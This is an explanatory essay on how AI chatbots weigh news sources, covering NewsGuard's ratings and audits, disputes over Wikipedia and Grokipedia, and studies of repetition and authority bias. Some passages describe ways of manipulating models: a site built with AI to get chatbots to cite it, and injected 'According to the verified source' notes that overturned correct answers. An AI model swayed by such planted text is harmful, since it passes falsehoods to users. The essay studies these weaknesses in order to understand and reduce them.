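Language models can rate the credibility of news sources when asked, and they have to make similar judgements whenever their search results conflict. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025). The rank correlation between the models' ratings was 0.79 on average, but their correlation with human experts' ratings was only 0.50. A correlation of 1 means that two raters put the outlets in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. All nine models favoured liberal outlets by default, and assigning a model a partisan role moved its ratings strongly towards that party's outlets. Larger models more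 often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. These models are now old, but they agreed with one another more than with experts, which is a reason for caution about letting several models vote on which sources to trust.

### What a rating of an outlet misses

A rating describes an outlet's usual practice, but an AI answer typically relies on one article. Radio France would presumably do well on NewsGuard's criteria, yet Perplexity used a satirical column from Radio France for its answer about Tesla. NewsGuard has a separate category for satire, but it applies to whole websites. An outlet's rating is therefore wrong for its unusually good or bad articles.

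Ratings are also sparser outside English and outside rich countries. NewsGuard operates in nine countries. Wikipedia's list governs only the English edition, and editors in other languages make their own decisions. NewsGuard deducts 5 points from publishers that withhold reporters' names to protect them, which penalizes outlets in dangerous places. NewsGuard concedes that this is a weakness of its system.

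New sites have no track record to rate. NewsGuard's rules give a site less than a year old the 12.5 points for corrections if the analyst finds no clear falsehoods that needed correcting. That's fair to an honest start-up, but it also helps a site set up a few months before an election.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 produced several such sites. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes *The Washington Post*'s tests of how chatbots answer election questions. ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Copilot did so in 75%. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and built it with AI to influence chatbots. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the *Post*'s second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending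 to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT also picked up pro-Democratic sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, whereas Google's products avoided promoting them.

### NewsGuard's audit of election answers

NewsGuard's analysts studied this kind of site in an audit that *Politico* published on September 25, 2026. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local news, and put election prompts involving those sites to seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and just one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The reported percentages correspond to 24 answers from each chatbot:

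| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29% |

Each chatbot gave so few answers that only the largest differences mean much. Claude's true rate on prompts like these could plausibly be between 31% and 69%. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may be due more to supply than to the chatbots' politics, since the progressive networks published much more often during the period.

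The 48.2% is also not an estimate for election answers in general, because the analysts wrote prompts involving these particular sites. It doesn't measure falsehood either, since a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. Readers lacked information about who was behind the sites. For example, Novaknown reports that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*, and that American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, whose web address dates only from May 2026. In 13 of the 168 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

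A reliability rating might not have kept these sites out. Suppose a site publishes nothing false but hides a partisan owner and covers only one side. Under NewsGuard's criteria, it could lose 18 points for one-sided coverage without disclosure, 12.5 for an undeclared point of view and 7.5 for hiding its owner. It would still pass with a score of 62. If it also named no editor, it would score 57 and fail. For sites like these, stating in the answer who owns the source would help readers more than a score.

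NewsGuard sells products meant to address the problem it measured. Its $4.95-a-month browser extension shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Since June 2026 it has also sold a $6-a-month chatbot that answers only from sources NewsGuard rates as reliable. The low disclosure rate is probably accurate, because anyone can see whether an answer calls a site partisan. NewsGuard had more room to influence the 48.2% figure through its choice of sites and prompts, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit independently.

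### The circularity argument

Critics of such schemes often ask who rates the raters. Spelled out, the argument behind the question has four premises:

1. A rating deserves trust only if someone has validated it, by checking that highly rated sources really are more accurate than others.
2. To check a source's accuracy, the validator needs a trusted standard to compare its claims with.
3. That standard is itself a source, such as a newspaper, an official record, a fact-checker or a panel of experts.
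4. This further source deserves trust only if someone has validated it as well.

Each validation therefore requires another. The series can continue for ever, return to an earlier source, or stop at one that people trust without validation. If none of these is acceptable, no rating deserves trust. Philosophers call the general version the problem of the criterion, and ancient Greek sceptics used it against every claim to knowledge.

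NewsGuard's rules are circular, because an analyst must decide which sources are credible in order to rate a source's credibility. NewsGuard counts a claim as false if there is "clear, credible evidence" against it, and rates a site more highly if it attributes information to "credible sources". This circularity is harmless when the evidence is a court record, but more worrying when it is a report from another outlet that NewsGuard has already rated highly.

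NewsGuard keeps a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims, audits other companies' chatbots for falsehoods, and uses the catalogue as a safeguard in its own chatbot. If its analysts wrongly listed a true claim as false, another company's chatbot could fail an audit for repeating it, while NewsGuard's chatbot would avoid the claim and appear more accurate.

### Three ways out of the circle

One reply to the argument is that independent raters agree, and anyone can check their agreement without a trusted standard. Suppose three raters each reach the right pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous verdict is right more than 98% of the time. But if two of the raters copy the third, a unanimous verdict is right only 80% of the time.

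Real raters fall between the two. Some copy openly, such as the Iffy Index, a well-known list of unreliable sites that takes its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Others consult the same fact-checkers. Language models are trained on overlapping text, which probably explains why they agree with each other so much more than with experts.

Agreement between people who distrust each other is better evidence of a source's reliability. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted various news sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets far more than hyperpartisan or fake ones. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, the ratings became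 much less useful when the researchers left out people who had never heard of a site, which weakens the result as evidence of accuracy. People had been marking sites down for being unfamiliar, which works against hoaxes but would also penalise an excellent new local newspaper.

Judging outlets by their track record on facts that were later settled is less circular than relying on the opinion of another newsroom. A validator could collect claims that were uncertain when published, such as who would win a council seat, whether a company would miss its debt payment or how many people a flood had killed, and score each outlet once the answer was known. The standard is then an event that many people with different interests observed. For the fare cut, the validator could compare each newspaper's early claims about ridership with an audited count a year later.

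Judging outlets by their track record is slow and takes a lot of data. To distinguish reliably between an outlet that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, a validator would need about 430 settled claims from each. New sites wouldn't have that many, and an outlet can change owners after building up a good record. Accuracy on election results is also weak evidence of accuracy on topics like secret military operations, where the facts may never come out. Some readers also reject the evidence used to settle claims, such as a certified election count, and won't accept a track record that depends on it.

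Defenders of NewsGuard and Wikipedia also point to their transparent procedures. NewsGuard publishes its criteria, names the people who worked on each rating and prints publishers' replies. Wikipedia's editors argue in public. This transparency lets critics identify the exact step they dispute. For example, someone who thinks NewsGuard should give more than 22 points to avoiding falsehoods can recalculate the scores with different weights. But a group can follow a published procedure faithfully and still reach the wrong verdict.

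Scientists once faced a similar circle with thermometers. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they solved this problem. They began with crude sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that matched those sensations in obvious cases, and then used the instruments to correct the sensations. Over time they kept the designs that gave the most consistent readings.

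That history is a good reason to reject the fourth premise. A starting point doesn't need prior validation if people are willing to revise it later. Raters can start from facts that hardly anyone disputes, identify the outlets that get those facts right, and cautiously rely on those outlets for harder questions. The argument does show that no rating is free of prior trust, but not that all ratings are equally good. It is strongest for subjects where few facts are ever settled.

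### The attack on NewsGuard

In the United States, the argument over who should rate sources has become a legal one. Brendan Carr, who chairs the country's communications regulator, accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, said NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

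A list of which sites passed and which failed can't show whether the raters were prejudiced. Nieman Lab (2018) described early ratings in which the conservative Daily Caller and Daily Wire passed. The sites that readers were told to treat with caution included Breitbart and Gateway Pundit on the right, and Daily Kos and Shareblue on the left. If more conservative than liberal sites fail overall, that could be because the raters are prejudiced or because the conservative sites are less accurate.

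Better evidence comes from changing who judges the news sites. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mohsen Mosleh, Rand and colleagues found that conservative social media users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. So an even-handed rater could well give low scores to more outlets on the right than on the left. The study did not test how NewsGuard rates individual outlets, and some of those ratings could still be biased.

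The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes a dispute that began in May 2025, when the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records, including documents on its methods and the identities of the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was retaliating against it for protected speech. The FTC dropped the demand in April. A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed.

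The appeal is now mainly about advertising. Advertisers use ratings to keep their ads off disreputable sites, and the FTC has restricted that practice through agreements with four of the largest advertising groups. It approved Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, effectively prevent Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. Dentsu, Publicis and WPP accepted similar terms in a settlement. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the terms limit the groups' ability to direct ads according to a third party's journalistic standards unless a client asks them to.

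NewsGuard filed its appeal brief on June 30, 2026, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At the hearing on October 6, the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

The court's ruling will not establish whether the ratings are accurate. NewsGuard's complaint (2026) relies on a Supreme Court opinion under which the government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. If that argument succeeds, it will protect inaccurate ratings as well as accurate ones.

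### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia has received letters from Congress but, so far, no comparable legal order. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia. He complained that the site's list of reliable sources undermines its neutrality and that AI systems pick up the resulting bias, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. The Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology* reports that he also asked how the foundation assigns sources to categories.

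In *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, a lawyer for the foundation answers that it doesn't assign them, and that volunteers write both the articles and the editorial policies through public discussion. This explains who decides but doesn't resolve the complaint, because a consensus of volunteers can lean one way if people of one political persuasion are more likely to volunteer. Holding the discussion in the open doesn't correct for the people who never join it.

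In an August 2025 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2025) cited an ADL report on anti-Israel bias among Wikipedia editors to support its concerns about manipulation of the site. Wikipedia's editors had already rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The circularity problem arises here because the report counts as good evidence only if the editors were wrong about the ADL, which is part of the dispute. A neutral investigator would have to examine the edits without relying on either side's judgment of the other.

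Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, has also criticized it and called for an end to its blacklists of sources. In 2026 he tried to start a project on "intellectual diversity" and recruited followers to help change the rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Wikipedia banned him for how he did this, according to a Techdirt article by Britta Gustafson, a longtime Wikipedia editor. Gustafson defends the ban, arguing that the draft project broke no rules but the recruiting did. That distinction is reasonable, because a consensus process can't work fairly if one side can bring in a crowd. But restricting recruitment also leaves people who think the regular editors are unrepresentative with no quick way to change who takes part.

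Elon Musk's company xAI instead offered a replacement for Wikipedia called Grokipedia, which opened in October 2025 with articles written by xAI's Grok model. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias in *What did Elon change?* (2025) and found that much of Grokipedia's text closely follows Wikipedia, but that it cites many more sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. Grokipedia has dozens of citations to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

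Supporters of Grokipedia could object that Wikipedia's list is itself in dispute. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer this objection, because Grokipedia also cited more low-quality sites according to ratings from outside scholars. Those ratings are separate from Wikipedia's, though probably not entirely independent. In extreme cases, such as a Stormfront thread used as a source on history, readers can judge the source themselves without a list.

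Grokipedia would also be a poor reference standard because a company controls it and a model writes it. Scoring Grok's answers against it would mostly measure how consistent Grok is with itself. Wikipedia has a milder form of the same problem, since other models were trained on it, but people outside the AI companies wrote it and can correct it when a model's answer exposes a mistake.

### A government standard without a definition

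The US government has avoided naming its own standard. In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out an executive order by President Trump and sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

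The truthfulness principle also requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The phrase "reliable information" also appears in a passage on developers' instructions to their models. The memorandum defines a language model but does not specify what makes information reliable or who should judge its reliability.

Its requirements are mostly paperwork. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For every new contract, they must request an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more assurance may ask for results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, or for features that make a model cite its sources. Agencies should also write contracts so that they can cancel if a supplier refuses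 to correct a violation. The rules don't apply to national security systems and expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

There is a case for leaving the term undefined, because an official list of reliable sources would let whichever party holds power decide what government software treats as true, and each new administration could rewrite it. But a supplier still has to choose sources, and it can lose a contract if an agency disagrees with the result. Suppose an agency's staff ask a model whether one of the agency's programmes worked. The agency reported that it did, but an outside auditor found that it didn't. The supplier could have the model treat the agency's reports as authoritative, or express uncertainty because the two findings conflict. Expressing uncertainty fits the memorandum's wording better, because an agency's reports are weak evidence of its own performance,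 but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to accept that reading.

The FTC may extend similar demands to products for the public. In July 2026 it invited comments on a draft "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy". In Techdirt, Mike Masnick called the draft unconstitutional and predicted that the FTC would use it to punish answers it considers "woke". Masnick is a fierce critic of the agency and his prediction may be wrong, but a regulator that penalises inaccurate answers must decide what is accurate. The FTC has already restricted how advertising companies may use outside ratings of the press.

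## Restricting answers to designated sources

A developer who has decided which sources are reliable can restrict the model to them. How much this helps depends on how well models choose between sources without this restriction.

### How models choose between conflicting sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables in each pair described the same invented person, building or event but disagreed on one detail, such as a woman's nationality. They credited each table to an invented source, for example the civil registry of a fictional town or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505, and asked the models about the disputed detail. Since the facts and sources were fictional, the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned about them in training.

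The team measured how much naming the sources changed a model's choice between table A and table B:

preference for A's source = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives table A's answer. If P(A) is 55% when neither table has a source, and 75% when A comes from the registry and B from the social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to pick A for other reasons. Because a table's position can also affect the choice, the team showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results over all pairs.

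All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. When both tables had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers.

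Repetition could reverse this ranking. When two social media users each had a table with the same answer, and a government agency had one table with a different answer, every model switched to the users' answer, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was nearly as large, 30 points, when the same user's table appeared twice, without the majority of sources that might justify switching. Listing both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

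Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better on the one small model the team tried. Combined with an instruction about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The models also rarely indicated that they couldn't tell which table was right. One version of the test included the option "Can't be answered", and seven of the 13 models gave it less than a 5% chance even when no sources were named and nothing in the prompt could settle the matter. These are fairly old models, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so current assistants may well do better. But an open web search returns many copies of the same text, and someone who wants to spread a falsehood can easily add more.

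### Deference to authority

A model may also follow a source that offers no evidence. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note overturned 45–88% of the previously correct answers. The eighth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most.

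Most of the models accepted the same wrong answer less often when it came from a user claiming to be an expert. Developers already train models not to agree with users too readily, but this training doesn't necessarily protect against a bad source. Kumar and Chopra looked for patterns of internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement in three of the open models. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 65–80 points, while removing the user pattern had a much smaller effect.

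Developers of restricted systems want some of this deference, since they present their documents to the model as reliable and expect it to follow them. But a mistake in a designated source will probably reach the user, even when the model would have answered correctly from memory. Restriction should reduce the number of bad documents a model sees, but each one may do more harm.

A familiar name can have a similar effect to the word "verified". In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models screenshots of news articles, changing only the newspaper's name, and asked whether each screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source. One model's odds of answering yes were about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* and about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the eight outlets largely matched their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, although it rated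 the *Daily Mail* too highly. Liao and Cao conclude that an outlet's identity outweighs the evidence in an article. However, their question was about the source, so a model that relied on the name was arguably answering it correctly. Asking whether the article was accurate would have been a better test.

### Four ways to restrict a system

A developer can copy chosen documents into a fixed store and let the model search only there. This controls which documents reach the model, but the model can still add information from its training. The store also becomes outdated unless someone keeps adding to it.

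A list of permitted sites is a looser restriction. The model searches the live web, so its results stay current, but its search tool returns pages only from the listed sites. NewsGuard's chatbot uses such a list, which includes news outlets, hospital systems, research universities and government websites, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. A list limits which sites the model can use but not which pages, so a satirical column or an old article on a permitted site can still appear in the results.

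The simplest method is to give the model an instruction such as "Answer only from the sources below". This makes a faithful answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On the FACTS document test, which includes such an instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 26% of the time.

The fourth method checks the answer after the model has written it. A grader compares each claim with the retrieved documents, and the system deletes any claim the grader doesn't find there. Suppose an answer has 16 supported claims and four unsupported ones, and the grader catches 80% of the unsupported claims but also wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. On average, 15.2 supported claims and 0.8 unsupported ones remain, which raises factual precision from 80% to 95%.

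Of the four checks, only this one changes the answer itself, and it can make the answer more slanted. Suppose a model writes that the drivers' union opposes the bus fare cut and passenger groups support it. If the store contains only articles about the union, the grader will find no support for the second half of the sentence, and the system will delete that half. The remaining text is accurate and supported, but it mentions only the union's position.

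Developers can combine these methods. Using a fixed store and checking the finished answer is much stricter than doing either alone, because the store limits what the model reads and the check limits what the model adds from memory.

### Fact-checking with the verdicts supplied

The strongest published figures in favour of restriction come from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated about 6,000 political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In one condition, the models relied only on their training or, for some models, a web search. In the other, they received summaries of PolitiFact articles retrieved from a database. The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%.

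These are scores for three of the models when the database supplied six summaries per claim. The two OpenAI models have separate search versions, which supplied the web results:

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

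DeVerna and colleagues ended each summary with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the rating, which was also the answer key. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries included the one about that claim. A program that copied the verdict from the matching summary would have been right 98% of the time, more often than any of the 15 models. The models' high scores therefore show that they can find and repeat a verdict, but give little indication of whether they can reach one from evidence.

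Removing the labels wouldn't entirely solve this, because the summaries also describe each article's main conclusion. A better test, which the study didn't include, would give the models evidence from sources other than PolitiFact, such as the statistics or voting records behind a claim, and compare their verdicts with PolitiFact's.

Web search also sometimes found the published answer. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. So the gap between 0.76 and 0.90 may mostly show that a known answer is easier to find in a small, well-organised database than on the whole web. Adding web search to the summaries raised GPT-4o's score slightly but lowered GPT-4o mini's, perhaps because the smaller model was worse at combining them.

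Repeating known verdicts is still useful, because politicians and social media users often repeat claims that someone has already checked. New claims are harder to handle. The researchers told the models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but when the search missed the matching article, the models often gave a verdict anyway. Developers therefore have to test separately whether a system declines to answer when its store has no matching article. The models in this study are now well out of date, so current ones may be better at recognising such gaps.

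### ChatEurope

ChatEurope, a joint project of European media organisations, gives some idea of what happens when the public uses a restricted chatbot outside a test. Its chatbot answers questions about EU affairs using only its partners' articles, which editors select for a database. The articles appear in seven languages, and the chatbot answers in all 24 official EU languages, with links to its sources. In December 2026, ChatEurope (2026) reported that users had sent almost 89,700 messages in its first 16 months, or about 180 a day.

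The team found it harder to make the model rely on the supplied articles than to load them into the database. They began with the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, so the team switched to a slower, more capable one. They also had to automate how articles were processed, because people asked about so many subjects that only a large and constantly updated collection could cover them.

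The chatbot did best on questions that named a topic, a place and a period. With vaguer questions, it was more likely to use articles from the wrong period. For example, a user who asks what the EU is doing about migration probably wants to know about this month, but an article from last year may match the question's wording just as well.

Only about 1% of users' questions to the ChatEurope chatbot were requests to check a fact or rumour, even though ChatEurope promotes its reliance on vetted articles. About 12% sought an explanation or context, 8% sought a summary of recent events, and 10% were about the chatbot itself, including whether it was neutral.

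Many people wanted advice on their own circumstances, such as how a rule applied to them after moving to another EU country. News articles rarely contain such advice, so adding more newspapers wouldn't help much, but other kinds of source might. ChatEurope (2026) has announced that the chatbot can also use data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, although official statistics don't show what pension a particular person will get.

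The ChatEurope team concludes that its approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. This is plausible, but the account is a press release and doesn't report an error rate, how often the chatbot declined to answer, or a comparison with an unrestricted chatbot. The team admits that it can't tell when a user has given up on a conversation, so it doesn't know how often the chatbot fails.

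### Propaganda on the open web

Unrestricted chatbots may also handle bad sources better than the experiments with invented tables suggest. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an article about a test it had run with NewsGuard. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

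They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", although Russia had shelled the building. All six corrected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false claim at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with four search engines, counting only complete failures, where a chatbot didn't challenge the claim at all or the only relevant links on a search engine's first page repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

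This standard was lenient on the search engines, because they could pass with one accurate link among several false ones, and a user might never click on it. That makes the chatbots' advantage more convincing. The AI summaries above search results didn't share that advantage and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories for which they appeared.

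AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' success didn't come from avoiding propaganda sites. Some answers examined where a claim came from. ChatGPT, for instance, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. Examining sources this way is an alternative to restricting them, since a model that recognises a bad source can read it without being misled, but chatbots don't yet do this reliably. Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, and Meta AI presented a fake magazine report as real, raising doubts only in its sixth paragraph.

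The result is more credible because NewsGuard sells a restricted chatbot and so had no commercial reason to want open ones to do well. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The test covered only 15 stories, all of which NewsGuard had already debunked, so there was usually accurate information to find. It included no restricted system, so it can't show which approach is better. The result does weaken the argument that a model with access to the whole web will repeat whatever propagandists publish.

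### What restriction costs

The most obvious drawback is that the designated sources may not contain the answer. NewsGuard's list excludes unreliable sites and every site that NewsGuard has never rated. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that the only correction of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and explained it in English. A chatbot limited to well-known English-language outlets would have missed it.

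Stale content is a particular problem for a fixed store. An article that gives a bus fare remains in the store after the fare changes, whereas on the open web a newer page would probably contradict it. Developers can reduce the problem by storing each article's date and showing it in the answer. But if nobody has added the new fare, the system cannot detect that the old one is wrong.

A restricted system also inherits any slant its sources share, and it can't draw on other sources for the missing side. Choosing sources by reliability rating doesn't necessarily prevent this. DeVerna and colleagues found that the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini tended to cite outlets with high NewsGuard scores and left-leaning audiences. A filter that removed low-rated outlets would have kept most of those citations. The study can't show whether the lean comes from a bias in the choice of sources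 or from differences in the outlets' accuracy.

Repetition can give an error too much weight even when every article in the store is reputable. If ten newspapers print the same mistaken news agency report and one prints a correction, the model receives ten copies of the error and one correction. Removing duplicates is difficult because newspapers shorten and rewrite agency reports, and because two similar articles may come from reporters who independently confirmed the same fact.

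The strangest cost arises when a model treats silence as denial. In the EBU and BBC study, Perplexity found no coverage of an event on 1tv.ge, the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, and inferred that the event hadn't happened. Absence of coverage is sometimes good evidence. If c is the chance that a source would have covered an event that really happened, and the source never reports events that didn't happen, then:

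P(event, given silence) = P(event) × (1 − c) / [P(event) × (1 − c) + 1 − P(event)]

Suppose a strike on the city's buses was as likely as not, and the store contains no report of one. If the store has every local newspaper, and the chance c that it would include a report of a strike is 95%, the lack of a report reduces the probability of a strike to about 5%. If the store has only national newspapers, and c is 30%, the probability falls only to about 41%. A model usually has no estimate of c for its own store, so the safest answer is that its sources don't mention a strike.

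### When it is worth declining to answer

All these costs reduce coverage, the share of questions that a system answers. What the user gets in exchange, if restriction works, is fewer errors. Suppose two systems face the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 570 | 30 | 400 | 95% |
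| Open | 833 | 147 | 20 | 85% |

Whether the restricted system is better depends on how harmful an error is. Under the scoring rule from Wei and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs p, the restricted system wins if:

570 − 30p > 833 − 147p

This simplifies to 117p > 263, so the restricted system scores higher only if p is above about 2.25, meaning that one error does more harm than 2.25 correct answers do good. For pub quiz questions, where p might be 0.5, the open system scores 760 and the restricted one 555. For drug doses, with p at 10, the open system scores −637 and the restricted one 270.

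The open system gives 380 more answers than the restricted one, 263 of them right and 117 wrong. Restriction is therefore worthwhile if the user would rather have no answer than one with a 69% chance (263/380) of being right. Most people would accept those odds when choosing a film, but not when deciding whether two medicines are safe together.

This calculation assumes that declining to answer does no harm, but that depends on what the user does next. A user who then asks a pharmacist loses a few minutes, while one who turns to a search engine may end up worse off, because search engines did worse than open chatbots in the NPR test.

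A developer can also combine the two systems by sending only the 400 declined questions to the open one and labelling its answers as coming from outside the designated sources. Suppose the open system answers 380 of them and gets 85% right, its overall rate. The combination then gets 893 questions right and 87 wrong, and the restricted system beats it only if p is greater than about 5.7. But the declined questions may be harder than average. If the open system got only 69% of those 380 right, the combination would do no better in total than the open system alone, although users who read the labels would still know which answers to trust more.

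### NewsGuard's false-claims audits

NewsGuard's regular audits show a similar trade-off in real chatbots. Its analysts ask leading chatbots about false claims in the news and record whether each answer repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to respond. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. The company called this a "structural tradeoff", since chatbots with live web search had stopped declining questions and started using unreliable pages as sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that the same changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

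Adding the results of two audits from the summer of 2025 gives the following percentages. The debunk rates for the two Augusts are whatever remains after the other two categories:

| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |

Between the two Augusts, correct answers rose by 14 percentage points and false ones by 17. By the scoring rule above, the newer chatbots were better only if the harm of repeating a falsehood is less than about 0.82 (14/17) times the benefit of debunking one. Few people would rate the harm of repeating propaganda that low, so the cautious chatbots of 2024 did better on these questions. But NewsGuard asks only about falsehoods already circulating. On ordinary questions, a much larger share of the answers that chatbots used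 to withhold would presumably have been right.

Whether chatbots improved also depends on whether refusals count as failures, and neither way of counting is wrong. NewsGuard (2025) said in its press release that the "average fail rate doubles". Two weeks earlier, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had defined the fail rate as falsehoods and refusals together. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year.

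Comparing two single months is also risky, because the analysts choose new false claims for each audit. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year. NewsGuard (2025) based its June figures on 330 answers, only 30 from each chatbot, and one unusually convincing hoax can mislead several chatbots at once.

Web search can't be the whole explanation for the rise either. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity already searched the web in 2024, so gaining web access can't explain its decline. Its model, its choice of pages or the pages themselves must have changed, unless the later claims were harder. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini about 17%, so chatbots with web access can differ widely.

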